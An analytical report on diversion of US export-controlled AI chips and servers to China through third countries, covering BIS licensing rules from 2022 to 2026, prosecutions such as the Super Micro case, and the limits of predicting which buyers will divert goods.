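# Diversion of controlled dual-use goods through third countries, and how well it can be predicted

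## What diversion is and which rules it breaks

Diversion occurs when export-controlled goods go to a user, place or use that the rules or the licence for the sale do not allow. The goods are mostly dual-use, a term for goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses, such as AI chips, machine tools and microelectronics. Governments let companies sell many of these abroad but restrict where they may end up. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sets and enforces these restrictions through the Export Administration Regulations. Since October 2022 BIS has required a licence to send the most capable AI chips to China, and much of the recent evidence on diversion concerns attempts to evade that requirement through companies in third countries.

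Suppose that in 2024 a manufacturer in California sells a server with eight Nvidia AI chips to a company in Malaysia, which stores it for three months and then sells it to a company in Shenzhen. The Department of Justice alleges a similar scheme in a pending case, in which people working with brokers for Chinese customers had a Southeast Asian company order servers, purportedly for its own use.

Shipping the server from California to Malaysia is an export, and shipping it on from Malaysia to China is a reexport, a shipment of goods under US export control from one foreign country to another. If the Malaysian company had sold the server to a neighbour in Kuala Lumpur, the sale would be an in-country transfer under US law, a change of end user or end use within one foreign country. The term "onward transfer" covers both reexports and in-country transfers.

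Transshipment differs from all of these because Malaysia is only a stop on the way. If the seller plans from the start to send the server to Shenzhen through a freight forwarder in Malaysia, the regulations treat the shipment as an export to China, whatever address is on the paperwork. Prosecutors describe a similar arrangement in the case of ALX Solutions, a California company. Export Compliance Daily (2025) reported that prosecutors found at least 20 shipments to shipping and forwarding firms in Singapore and Malaysia. The payments to ALX came from companies in Hong Kong and China, not from those firms.

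Export paperwork also names the parties that receive and use the goods. An intermediate consignee, often a forwarder, takes delivery on someone else's behalf. The ultimate consignee is the principal party abroad that receives the goods, and the end user is whoever finally uses them. In legitimate trade, one company is often both ultimate consignee and end user. The paperwork for the ALX shipments listed forwarders as ultimate consignees. *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, includes this among the red flags in the complaint, since a forwarder has no use for an AI server.

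### How the controls follow the goods

Goods of US origin stay under the US regulations wherever they are and however often they change hands. So the Malaysian company needs a US licence to send the server on to Shenzhen, even if it has no office, staff or bank account in the United States.

A product assembled abroad can still fall under US export rules. Applied Materials, which makes chipmaking equipment, moved some assembly and testing to South Korea after BIS added a customer to its Entity List, which names foreign parties that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. The company's compliance staff reasoned that the Korean work had made the machines foreign. BIS disagreed, and the company agreed in February 2026 to pay about $252 million, twice the value of the transactions and the most the statute allows, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year-in-Review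 and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). The German firm Bosch paid about $36 million over sensors and software produced in its German plants. It needed a US licence under a foreign direct product rule because major equipment in those plants derived from US technology and Bosch knew that Huawei or its affiliates would be the end users. A similar rule covers advanced chips worldwide, which matters because Nvidia's suppliers make most of them in Taiwan.

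BIS also penalizes transfers within a single country. In January 2026 it reached a $1.5 million settlement with a European company whose Chinese subsidiary had transferred chipmaking items to a listed foundry in China.

According to Morrison Foerster, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the item's classification, the destination country, the end user and the end use. Weak chips can go almost anywhere without a licence, while strong ones need one for some countries. Sales to a buyer on the Entity List need a licence even if the buyer is in a friendly country. The Affiliates Rule, which would extend listing to companies at least half owned by listed parties, is suspended until January 10, 2027. Some uses require a licence whoever the buyer is.

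### What the seller has to know

When a license requirement depends on the item and its destination, the exporter's state of mind hardly matters for a civil penalty. Applied Materials paid a penalty even though its error was applying the wrong legal test. Knowledge is decisive when the requirement depends on how the item will be used, or when the question is whether a manufacturer is liable for what its buyer did next.

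The regulations define knowledge to include both positive knowledge and awareness of a high probability that something is so or will happen. Officials may infer that awareness from a person's conscious disregard of known facts or wilful avoidance of them. The case of Cadence Design Systems, which sells chip-design software, illustrates how BIS applies the standard. One of Cadence's Chinese customers, Central South CAD Center, was an alias of the National University of Defense Technology, a listed party. BIS alleged that Cadence had "reason to know" this and, as Miller & Chevalier quote the agency, "awareness of circumstances that should have prompted further diligence". BIS also brought charges over exports to an associated entity that took place after Cadence's lawyers had spotted the link. The company pleaded guilty in the parallel criminal case, and its penalties and forfeitures came to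 $140 million.

In the Malaysian example, the company that bought the server has broken the rules, but under this standard the manufacturer has not if it had no reason to doubt its buyer, even though the server is now in Shenzhen. The manufacturer's position is much worse if the payment came from Shenzhen or the buyer owned no building that could power the server.

Sellers try to protect themselves by getting signed assurances from buyers. The Department of Justice alleges that in October 2023 a defendant named English ordered 750 servers for about $170 million on behalf of a Thai company and signed a certificate that they were not destined for China. Such a certificate helps the manufacturer show good faith. It also helps prosecutors show that the signer acted knowingly or wilfully, as criminal cases require. But it is weak evidence of where the servers will go, because an honest buyer and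 a smuggler would both sign it.

### Which chip sales needed a licence, 2022 to 2026

In the invented example, the Malaysian company breached the rule on reexports to China. That does not mean anyone also breached a licence, because there may never have been one.

The October 2022 controls applied to China but not to the Gulf, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, although Nvidia disclosed in August 2023 that the US government had told it to seek licences for some sales to the Middle East. BIS widened the rules from November 17, 2023. One change required a licence for advanced chips going to countries in its groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, except some close partners. These groups cover countries that raise national-security or missile-technology concerns or are under a US arms embargo. The list in Trade Compliance Resource Hub (2025) includes Bahrain, and the other Gulf monarchies are also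 in these groups. So were Vietnam, Laos, Cambodia and Myanmar, but not Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia.

The other change required a licence for sales to any buyer that was headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in Macau or a D:5 country (the arms-embargo group, which includes China), wherever the buyer itself was located. Sales to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Malaysia therefore needed a licence even when sales to an independent Malaysian firm did not.

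In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements worldwide. Two days before the compliance date of May 15, 2025, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule, and it never enforced it. Exports to Malaysia and its neighbours therefore remained under the existing rules.

The rules for the Gulf after that announcement are less clear. In guidance of May 31, 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) described its non-enforcement policy as covering the destination-based licence requirements for advanced chips, except where the buyer had a parent in Macau or a D:5 country. Read literally, this means that a Gulf buyer with no such parent faced no enforced requirement. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) supports that reading, since it describes the rule of November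 2026 as restoring requirements for the three groups. But Miller & Chevalier took the May guidance to mean that the regulations from before the Diffusion Rule had stayed in place. The Commerce Department also kept authorising individual sales. In November 2025 it announced approval for large purchases by G42 of Abu Dhabi and Humain of Saudi Arabia, which suggests that at least some of those involved still thought approval necessary. A further rule in July 2026 gave the United Arab Emirates more favourable treatment. For this period it seems safest to treat the licence status of a Gulf shipment as uncertain unless the licence itself is on record.

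The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which BIS considers to have an unusually high risk of diversion. BIS filed the rule on November 16, 2026, and it took effect on publication on November 19. The press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), dated November 15, does not name the five countries. Buyers with a headquarters or an ultimate parent in the United States are exempt, provided the seller reports the sale. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to the list.

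The table shows how the rules apply to advanced chips and the servers that contain them, excluding special cases such as buyers on the Entity List.

| Date of sale | Buyer in Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Indonesia, no Chinese parent | Buyer in a Gulf state, no Chinese parent | Subsidiary of a Chinese company, in either region |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2022 to November 16, 2023 | No licence | No licence under the published rules | No licence under the published rules |
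| November 17, 2023 to May 12, 2025 | No licence | Licence | Licence |
| May 13, 2025 to November 18, 2026 | No licence | Uncertain | Licence |
| From November 19, 2026 | Licence, unless the buyer or its parent is American | Licence, with easier treatment for the UAE | Licence |

In most of the Southeast Asian cases now in court, the sale to the first buyer needed no licence if that buyer was what it appeared to be. EconoTimes' *Five U.S. Cases Trace Alleged Routes for Nvidia Equipment to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors in a Los Angeles case said this about Malaysia and Singapore. The offence is sending the goods on to China without a licence, or using false papers to hide that shipment. Most of the Malaysian companies that bought AI servers between 2022 and late 2026 never had to apply for a licence, so anyone measuring risk cannot get a full list of these buyers from BIS licence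 files.

### Resale, diversion and remote use

Press accounts tend not to distinguish between lawful reexport, unlawful diversion and remote use of chips over a network. The three are easy to tell apart in simple cases. A Malaysian distributor that sold a server to an independent Singaporean bank in 2024 made a lawful reexport. The same distributor would have diverted the server if it had sold it to a buyer in Shenzhen without a licence. A customer in Shenzhen who rents time on a server in Malaysia uses chips that stay in Malaysia.

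The Thai order shows how close the first two can be. Of its 750 servers, 600 contained a chip that needed a licence for China. Judged by item and destination alone, the other 150 could apparently have gone there lawfully, even in the same consignment and under the same false story. So arrival in China does not prove diversion. Some quite powerful chips may also go there under licence. Since January 15, 2026, BIS has reviewed applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, whereas before it presumed denial. But Baker McKenzie note that the policy covers only exports from the United States. A reseller in Malaysia therefore cannot use it to send China an H200 it already has in stock.

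Diversion can happen without the goods crossing a border. Suppose the Malaysian company sells its server to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese AI company. Customs records show an ordinary import and nothing after it, but the sale is an in-country transfer to a buyer with a Chinese parent, which has needed a licence since November 2023. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, described uncertainty over whether Chinese firms had obtained Nvidia's Blackwell chips through subsidiaries in countries like Malaysia after BIS shelved the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) thought the rollback had left real ambiguity, but BIS said the licence requirement had been there all along. If the subsidiary bought directly from the American manufacturer, the sale was still unlawful without a licence, but there was no onward transfer.

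Remote use is the hardest case to classify because its legal status has just changed. Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) recounts that BIS advised in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network fell outside the regulations. A data center could therefore rent chips to a Chinese customer even if nobody could legally have shipped them to that customer. There were some limits, including a BIS policy statement of May 2025 on AI model training. *U.S. tightens controls on remote access to AI technology amid Nvidia fallout* (McQue, 2026) reported suspicions that Megaspeed International, a data center company in Singapore, sold Chinese companies remote access to US chips. If that was all it did, with chips it had bought lawfully, it diverted nothing under the older reading. The answer is different if the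 chips themselves went on to China or if a Chinese parent company was behind the purchase, and the rental business alone is not enough to establish whether either happened.

Under the rule of November 19, 2026, a seller now needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go into a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a significant volume of computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a D:5 country. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of those operations. Nvidia's H100 rates about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s, or 95 servers of eight chips each. Operators must add together the totals for data centers that they network to work as one. Commercial recommender systems, such as those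 of online retailers, are exempt.

A data center that bought chips for local customers also needs a licence if it later begins renting them above the threshold to a Chinese company, even though the chips have not moved. Operators who were already doing this have 90 days from the effective date, until mid-February 2027, to obtain one. A single eight-chip server rented to a customer in Shenzhen remains far below the threshold on its own. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's statements about the legality of earlier arrangements significant but contestable, so the new rule alone is weak grounds for counting past rentals as violations.

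### The question to predict

In this report, predicting diversion means estimating how likely a particular recipient is to pass the goods on unlawfully within a set period, given what a seller or licensing officer can know at the time of sale.

A prediction made "at the time of sale" can use only what was known by then. That can include the buyer's ownership, trading history, premises and source of payment, as well as the results of earlier end-use checks, which are visits US officials make to foreign buyers. It can't include a check that the buyer fails a year after delivery.

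"Unlawfully" has to mean in breach of the rules in force when the onward transfer took place. For example, a Malaysian firm that bought a server in early 2023 and sold it to a Chinese company's local subsidiary that December broke a requirement introduced after the purchase. Remote rental counts only from November 19, 2026, and only above the threshold. It should still be tallied separately, because the signs that a company will rent out its machines probably differ from the signs that it will ship them elsewhere.

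The recipient is the first foreign company to take the goods, but this definition is hard to apply when that company was only a name on a form. In the Thai case, the defendants allegedly named Thai companies as the purchasers of goods they always meant for China. An exporter screening orders would still want a warning about such a transaction. But recording it as a Thai company's decision to divert would make real Thai buyers look more likely to divert goods than they are, so the data should show whether the named company ever acted as the recipient.

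The length of the period is a choice, but it has to be the same for every buyer, because a company that has held its servers for four years has had more chances to sell them than one that took delivery last spring.

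## Prosecutions over AI servers sent on to China

Court cases give the most detailed accounts of what happened to particular servers after a sale, because investigators can obtain invoices, warehouse footage and private messages. Much of the detail is still allegation that no judge or jury has examined.

### The Super Micro case

The largest case, *United States v. Liaw*, concerns servers from Super Micro Computer, a California company that builds Nvidia's chips into machines for data centers. In March 2026 federal prosecutors in Manhattan charged three people: Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw, a co-founder and board member in charge of business development; Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang, a manager in the Taiwan office; and Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun, a broker who had worked for the company as a contractor.

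The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* describes the alleged scheme, which Liaw denies. Working with brokers who had customers in China, Liaw and Chang allegedly directed executives at a Southeast Asian company, "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers as if for its own use. The defendants and the executives prepared false documents to persuade Super Micro's staff that Company-1 was the end user. Super Micro often assembled the servers in the United States, shipped them to its own facilities in Taiwan and delivered them from there to Company-1. A logistics company then repacked them in unmarked boxes for shipment to China.

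As Company-1's purchases grew, Super Micro's compliance staff put shipments on hold and began audits, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary that draws on the indictment. Company-1 apparently lacked data centers with enough space and power to run so many servers, and Chang allegedly helped produce false leases to conceal this. He is also accused of arranging for a "friendly" auditor and of working with Company-1's executives to control access during audits. Liaw and Chang allegedly tried to get the holds lifted.

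Prosecutors say the real servers were already in China by the time Super Micro audited Company-1 in August 2025. The conspirators had put thousands of non-working replicas in their place. They reused some of these replicas in December 2025 for a post-shipment verification, an end-use check that the Commerce Department makes after delivery. Surveillance cameras recorded Sun and another broker relabelling the replicas beforehand. Sun also allegedly made false statements to the Commerce officer during the visit, according to AsiaOne's *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers* (2026).

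Prosecutors describe the replicas as an attempt to pass the government's inspection but do not say whether the officer was fooled. On December 8, 2026, Attorney General Todd Blanche said the Justice Department had been investigating the case for over a year. Investigators may therefore have already suspected Company-1 when the officer arrived, which makes it hard to count the visit as either a failed inspection or one that exposed the scheme.

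US licensing officers may never have reviewed these orders, because sales to a genuine buyer in much of Southeast Asia needed no licence at the time. If so, the main check was Super Micro's own compliance staff, who were opposed by a co-founder of the company.

Company-1 counts as a recipient for the purpose of prediction, since it took delivery and rented warehouses. But a seller judging Company-1 by its file would have relied on documents that the seller's own managers had allegedly helped to falsify.

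### How much reached China

Prosecutors allege that servers worth $510 million were diverted between late April and mid-May 2025. That figure appears in the Manhattan prosecutors' announcement, in the parallel one from Washington, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, and in the summary that cites the indictment directly. Some secondary accounts give $150 million, probably because someone swapped the first two digits.

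The $2.5 billion in most headlines is, according to the March announcement, the value of what Company-1 bought from Super Micro in 2024 and 2025. Press reports often describe it as the value of the servers diverted to China. Prosecutors say that "massive quantities" of servers went to China, but the only figure they give for those servers is a minimum of $510 million over about three weeks. The total value diverted could be close to $2.5 billion or well below it.

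In another case, the Thai order of October 2023 came to about $170 million for 750 servers, or roughly $227,000 each. At that price, $510 million would buy about 2,250 servers and $2.5 billion about 11,000. The real numbers would be lower if many of the servers contained the newer, more expensive B200 chips. Either way, the estimate is consistent with the allegation that the conspirators needed thousands of replicas.

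The three weeks ended around the compliance date of the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have extended licensing requirements to Southeast Asia. A rush to beat that deadline would explain why a fifth of two years' purchases went to China in those three weeks, though this is a guess based on the dates. If the guess is right, estimating a full year's flow from those weeks would greatly overstate it.

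### The new indictment and the defendants

The indictment of December 8, 2026 replaced the earlier one and added Shuwei "Sam" Shao, a Chinese businessman. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Defendants Charged in Superseding Indictment with Conspiring to Divert U.S. Technology* (2026), Blanche accused Shao of using his companies as a front, allegedly to hide that his orders were for Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company, and for customers in China. The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026) reports allegations that Shao also financed the purchases and coordinated the shipments. According to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026), the department told reporters that one of his companies develops components for Chinese missile and radar systems.

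US authorities began investigating Megaspeed in 2024. Super Micro says it blocked the company from February 2025, and Nvidia put it on a no-sale list that June. The new indictment alleges that Liaw still messaged Shao in July 2025, urging him to order 256 servers quickly, according to the Associated Press report in Gulf News' *Nvidia chip diversion* (2026).

Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026) adds that Liaw allegedly asked Sun to order more than 1,000 servers through a Japanese company, with Megaspeed as the real buyer. Inquisitr produces its stories with AI tools, so this detail needs checking against the indictment. If it is accurate, Megaspeed was still the buyer after being blocked, but under another company's name, which a screening system that checks only for known names would miss.

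Sun is the only defendant in the case known to have pleaded guilty. He did so on October 8, 2026, under a deal with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case 'fixer' pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He admitted conspiring to violate export controls, smuggle goods, defraud the United States and obstruct justice. His sentencing is due in September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial. Chang and Shao are fugitives.

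Sun's conspiracy plea is an admission that he agreed with at least one other person to break the rules. It does not establish whether Liaw took part, and it confirms the dollar figures only if Sun accepted them as part of his deal. The subheading of the December announcement nevertheless presents the accusation as fact, with the words "The Defendants Unlawfully Diverted Significant Quantities" and no "allegedly".

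### Replies from Super Micro and Nvidia

Super Micro is not a defendant and says its own people deceived it. Its chief executive, Charles Liang, wrote in March 2026 that the company was "deeply saddened and shocked". It cut ties with the three men, appointed an acting chief compliance officer and said it was cooperating with investigators. Its independent directors opened an inquiry with help from a law firm and a consultancy. In August the company said its current senior leaders had not known about the scheme, Constantin reported. In December it blamed "three rogue individuals" for subverting its compliance process.

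The indictment partly supports this account, because compliance staff did stop shipments and order audits. However, one of the three individuals, Liaw, was a co-founder who sat on the board. When staff raised concerns about suspicious purchases, he allegedly pressed them to "speed up their compliance review". If prosecutors are right, staff noticed the problem but lacked the authority to stop him. Super Micro's directors would need to explain why, even if nobody else in senior management knew about the problem.

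Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, told members of Congress in early December 2026 that the company had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted Nvidia's chips, and he promised to "get to the bottom" of the matter. Prosecutors unsealed the new indictment the following week, and Nvidia said it was cooperating with the government. It had already told the US securities regulator that its quarterly report would be late because it was examining possible export control violations and reviewing its disclosures.

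Huang's statement, even if sincere, is weak evidence about where the chips went. In the Super Micro case, Nvidia's chips passed to a server manufacturer, then to Company-1, and then to recipients in China. A chipmaker does not automatically see the last two transfers. Nvidia's lack of evidence of diversion would be informative only if it had looked for the servers after delivery and its checks could distinguish a working server from a replica.

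Megaspeed, which faces no charges in the case, says it conducts "legitimate and lawful business" and has procedures for complying with US export controls. It has also said it is investigating internally.

### Other cases in the United States

On October 1, 2026, federal agents arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a technology company in California's San Gabriel Valley. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million worth of AI servers to China using false paperwork and shipments through third countries. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *California Man Arrested for Smuggling More Than $300 Million* (2026), an FBI official said that Lui had allegedly sold the technology to "the Chinese government", but the prosecutor quoted there said only that the servers went to China. Researchers studying state-backed buyers should look for the customers' names in the court record before relying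 on the FBI official's description.

In a Houston case, Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty on October 10, 2025 to smuggling and unlawful export activities. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they and others exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia H100 and H200 chips. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. authorities shut down major China-linked AI tech smuggling network*, they falsified shipping papers to disguise the goods and the recipients. More than $50 million in wire transfers from China helped pay for the scheme.

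The $160 million includes attempts, so it is not the value of what arrived. Officials also seized more than $50 million in the wider operation. The headings of both announcements describe what was seized as advanced chips, but the text of the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* counts "Nvidia technologies and cash" together, so the chips alone may have been worth less.

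Prosecutors brought linked charges against Fanyue "Tom" Gong, who owns a technology company in New York, and Benlin Yuan, who ran the Virginia subsidiary of a large Beijing IT company. Gong's associates allegedly bought chips through straw purchasers, who buy in their own name for somebody else. They claimed that the customers were in the United States or in countries to which exports needed no licence. Workers at American warehouses then replaced Nvidia's labels with those of an invented brand, and the export papers described the chips as generic computer parts.

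Yuan allegedly helped organise inspectors for the relabelled chips and agreed to tell them not to mention China. After federal authorities detained some of the equipment, he allegedly discussed what story might get it released. Gong and Yuan were arrested in late 2025. The announcement describes the claims against them as accusations, unlike those that Hsu admitted.

These Texas cases barely involve a third country. For at least some of the chips, the conspirators invented the foreign customer they described to their suppliers. A careful review of Malaysian or Singaporean buyers would not have found such a scheme, because none of them took part.

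In November 2025 the Justice Department announced charges in Florida against four people over exports of chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. Two of them controlled Janford Realtor, an American front company that had never taken part in a property deal despite its name. Another defendant's electronics company in Alabama supplied the chips.

Prosecutors said the group sent 400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips to China between October 2024 and January 2025. Investigators stopped two further exports, of ten Hewlett Packard Enterprise supercomputers with H100 chips and 50 separate H200 chips. The defendants allegedly received about $3.9 million from China to fund the purchases. This is far less than the Super Micro figures, which suggests that prosecutors also pursue smaller schemes.

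In the Thai case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* names Stanley Yi Zheng, Matthew Kelly and Tommy Shad English as the defendants. Unlike in the other cases, the purchases never went through, so the order for 750 servers is evidence of what the defendants allegedly intended but did not add to the number of servers in China.

### Singapore's fraud charges

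Singapore brought its first charges in February 2025, against Aaron Woon, Alan Wei and Li Ming. Prosecutors accused Woon and Wei of deceiving a server supplier in 2024 by claiming that the goods would go only to authorised end users. They accused Li of telling a supplier in 2023 that the end user would be a company called Luxuriate Your Life.

K. Shanmugam, then Singapore's minister for law and home affairs, said in March 2025 that an anonymous tip had prompted the investigation. The servers came from Dell and Super Micro, were worth about $390 million and had gone from Singapore to Malaysia. He said the authorities did not yet know whether Malaysia was the servers' final destination.

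Singapore's authorities charged fraud because they had to work with Singaporean law, under which a false promise to a supplier is a crime regardless of US export law. Ministers said in early 2025 that Singapore had no legal obligation to enforce another country's unilateral export controls, though it would not tolerate businesses using the country to evade them.

To convict the men, a court would have to find that they lied about the end users, but not that any server reached China. A conviction would therefore be good evidence of deception by a first buyer, but anyone compiling a record of diversions would need to establish separately where the servers ended up.

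In July 2025, Malaysia's trade ministry began to require a permit for the export, transshipment or transit of advanced AI chips of American origin. Since then, a Malaysian company that secretly sends such chips to China may break Malaysian law as well as American law, which gives local authorities their own reason to investigate. The Straits Times reported that China's government has denied a separate claim by US officials that a former Megaspeed executive had links to Chinese intelligence.

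The table sets these cases beside that of ALX Solutions.

| Case | Goods and value | Dates | Route | Intermediary's apparent business | False statement | How it came to light | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | Servers with B200, H100 and H200 chips; $2.5 billion in sales | 2024 to 2025 | US, Taiwan, Southeast Asia, China | Company with its own data centers | Company-1 was the end user | FBI and Commerce investigation | Sun admitted conspiracy; charges against Liaw, Chang and Shao pending |
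| Lui | AI servers; over $300 million | Arrest in October 2026 | US, third countries, China | Technology company | False paperwork | FBI investigation | Alleged |
| Hao Global | H100 and H200 chips; at least $160 million, including attempts | October 2024 to May 2025 | US to China, Hong Kong and elsewhere | Houston company | Wrong goods and recipients on shipping papers | Commerce, Homeland Security and FBI investigation | Admitted by Hsu and the company |
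| Gong and Yuan | Nvidia chips | Arrests in late 2025 | US warehouses to China and Hong Kong | Technology and IT companies | Generic computer parts for permitted customers | Same investigation; authorities detained some equipment | Alleged when charged |
| Janford Realtor | 400 A100 chips, plus two exports that investigators stopped | September 2023 to November 2025 | US, Malaysia and Thailand, China | Real estate | False destination | Federal investigation | Alleged when charged |
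| ALX Solutions | AI chips; tens of millions of dollars | October 2022 to July 2025 | US, Singapore and Malaysia, China | Shipping and forwarding firms | Forwarders were the ultimate consignees | Federal investigation | Alleged when charged |
| Thai order | 750 servers; about $170 million | Order in October 2023 | US, Thailand, China (planned) | Thai companies buying for themselves | Servers were not destined for China | Federal investigation | Alleged; purchase never completed |
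| Singapore | Dell and Super Micro servers; about $390 million | 2023 to 2024 | Singapore, Malaysia, then unknown | Companies buying for approved users | False end users | Anonymous tip | Alleged when charged |

The values in the table can't be added up to get the amount diverted. Some are for sales to an intermediary, one includes failed attempts, and the Thai figure is for an order that nobody fulfilled. Some sales may also be counted twice, because the Manhattan and Singapore cases both involve Super Micro servers and cover overlapping periods.

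### What recurs and what differs

Compliance lawyers often advise exporters to be wary of new companies, and the cases offer some support for this, but less than one might expect. Prosecutors said that ALX was founded shortly after the United States began to require licences for the chips the company exported. Janford Realtor is more notable for its supposed business, which had nothing to do with computing, and Company-1, in the Super Micro case, for how much it bought.

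A mismatch between the goods and the buyer's business comes up more often than a recent founding date. Company-1 allegedly needed false leases because it lacked the data-center space for its servers, and a real estate firm had no obvious use for supercomputers. The forwarders in the ALX case fit the same pattern. A seller can check for this before shipping by asking where the machines will run and whether the site has enough power. But documents alone may not be enough, since leases can be faked, so someone independent of the people who want the sale has to visit the site.

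Money from China is another common feature. It reached Hao Global, ALX and the Janford group, and Shao allegedly financed purchases for Megaspeed. This sign is harder for a manufacturer to use, because when a Houston company receives the money and then pays its supplier, the supplier sees an ordinary American payment. A bank or an investigator with a subpoena may see both transfers. Payment records could therefore be a strong sign of diversion but unavailable to the person deciding whether to ship.

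Several cases also involve brokers and straw purchasers, which makes it hard to identify the buyer, because the company on the order, the person who arranged it and the customer who paid can all be different. Every case involves false statements, partly because prosecutors rely on them to prove knowledge, so a scheme with no false document is less likely to reach court.

The cases differ most in the dishonest party's place in the supply chain. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors accuse people inside the manufacturer. Hsu was the exporter, as Lui allegedly was. In Singapore, the suspects dealt with the supplier on the buyers' behalf. Only the Super Micro and Singapore cases clearly involve foreign companies that took delivery of servers as the supposed buyers. In the others, the foreign company was a forwarder, was only a name on an order, was invented, or had an unclear role. The eight prosecutions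 therefore provide perhaps two clear examples of a foreign recipient passing goods on, which is the behaviour to be predicted. Even in the Singapore case, the final destination was unknown when the minister described the case.

### From the cases in court to all buyers

Even so, there is no longer any reasonable doubt that people have organised the illegal export of advanced Nvidia chips to China, because Hsu, Hao Global and Sun have admitted their crimes. The allegations also describe in detail how an intermediary can get past a signed certificate, a compliance hold and a warehouse audit. Manufacturers can use those details to improve their checks, even without knowing how many of their customers are dishonest.

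The number of known cases doesn't show how much diversion takes place, because it also depends on what share the authorities detect. Eight cases could be most of ten schemes or a small part of several hundred, and there is no way to tell which from the indictments. For the same reason, the run of new charges in 2026 could mean that smuggling had grown, that investigators had more resources, or that cases begun in earlier years had reached court. Estimates of the total have to come from other kinds of evidence.

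Prosecutors also see some kinds of scheme more easily than others. Liaw, Hsu, Lui and Gong all lived in the United States, where agents could arrest them and search their offices. If a Malaysian company buys servers for its own use, then changes its mind and sells them to a firm in Shenzhen, there may be nobody in the United States to charge and no American accomplice whose messages reveal the sale. The prosecutions therefore probably include too few schemes in which a foreign buyer acted alone, compared with those that had an American organiser. Schemes by lone foreign buyers are closer to what an exporter wants to predict about its foreign customers.

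Public charges also lag behind purchases. Company-1 began buying the servers at issue in 2024, but the first public charges came in March 2026 and the allegations about Shao in December. Anyone who used only public charges to sort buyers into honest and dishonest at the end of 2025 would have classed Company-1 as honest. Many companies that bought servers in 2025 and 2026 may be in the same position now, so the absence of a prosecution is weak evidence that a recent buyer kept its machines.

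Judging whether a feature shared by these cases is a useful warning sign also requires knowing how common it is among honest buyers. Suppose that most of the prosecuted intermediaries had bought more servers than they could house. Honest companies may also buy ahead of their capacity, perhaps because a data center is late or because they expect a chip shortage. Indictments don't cover honest buyers, so the comparison has to draw on records of ordinary customers.

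## The wider record of penalties and convictions

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sends Congress a yearly list of the people and companies it has penalized or its investigations have helped convict. Its *Annual Report to Congress* for fiscal 2025 (October 2024 to September 2025) covers far more than AI servers, so it gives some idea of how often third-country diversion appears in ordinary enforcement.

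BIS counted 65 convictions but lists only 63 by name, because courts sealed the other two sentencings. It also lists 53 administrative orders, which include settlements, emergency bans on exporting, and longer bans on people with criminal convictions. Most entries have a line or two on the goods and where they went.

The counts below are based only on those descriptions. An entry counts as a firearms case if it mentions guns, gun parts or ammunition. It counts as a dual-use case if it describes commercial equipment, components, chemicals or software sent to a restricted country or party, unless the case was mainly about theft, drug smuggling or aviation fraud. Orders about whole aircraft have their own row because most concern airlines that flew their planes into Russia. An entry counts as having a third-country route only if it names a country the goods passed through other than the United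 States and the final destination.

| Type of case | Convictions | Convictions naming a third country | Orders | Orders naming a third country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firearms | 28 | 0 | 21 | 0 |
| Dual-use goods, except whole aircraft | 18 | 0 | 12 | 2 |
| Whole aircraft | 0 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Other | 17 | 0 | 8 | 0 |
| Total | 63 | 0 | 53 | 5 |

Firearms make up 44% of the convictions and 40% of the orders. Twelve of the 28 firearms convictions involved Mexico. Of the 18 dual-use convictions, nine involved Russia, five mainland China, two Iran, one Hong Kong and one Venezuela. No entry on either list mentions AI chips.

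Three of the five orders that name a third country concern aircraft that flew into Russia from another country, with no resale involved. In one, a private jet flew from the Maldives to Moscow in March 2022 and stayed for 25 days. The other two orders, against the freight forwarder Kirill Gordei and the industrial supplier Andritz, concern dual-use goods that reached their destination through a named third country.

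Counting stolen night-vision gear, drones, smugglers' aircraft and similar cases as dual-use would raise the convictions in that row from 18 to about 30. Among the added cases, only the five entries for a single theft ring hint at a route. Its goods went "to Mexico and Hong Kong", but those were probably two separate destinations. The lists also count defendants and orders, not schemes, and Cadence, the chip-design software company, is on both.

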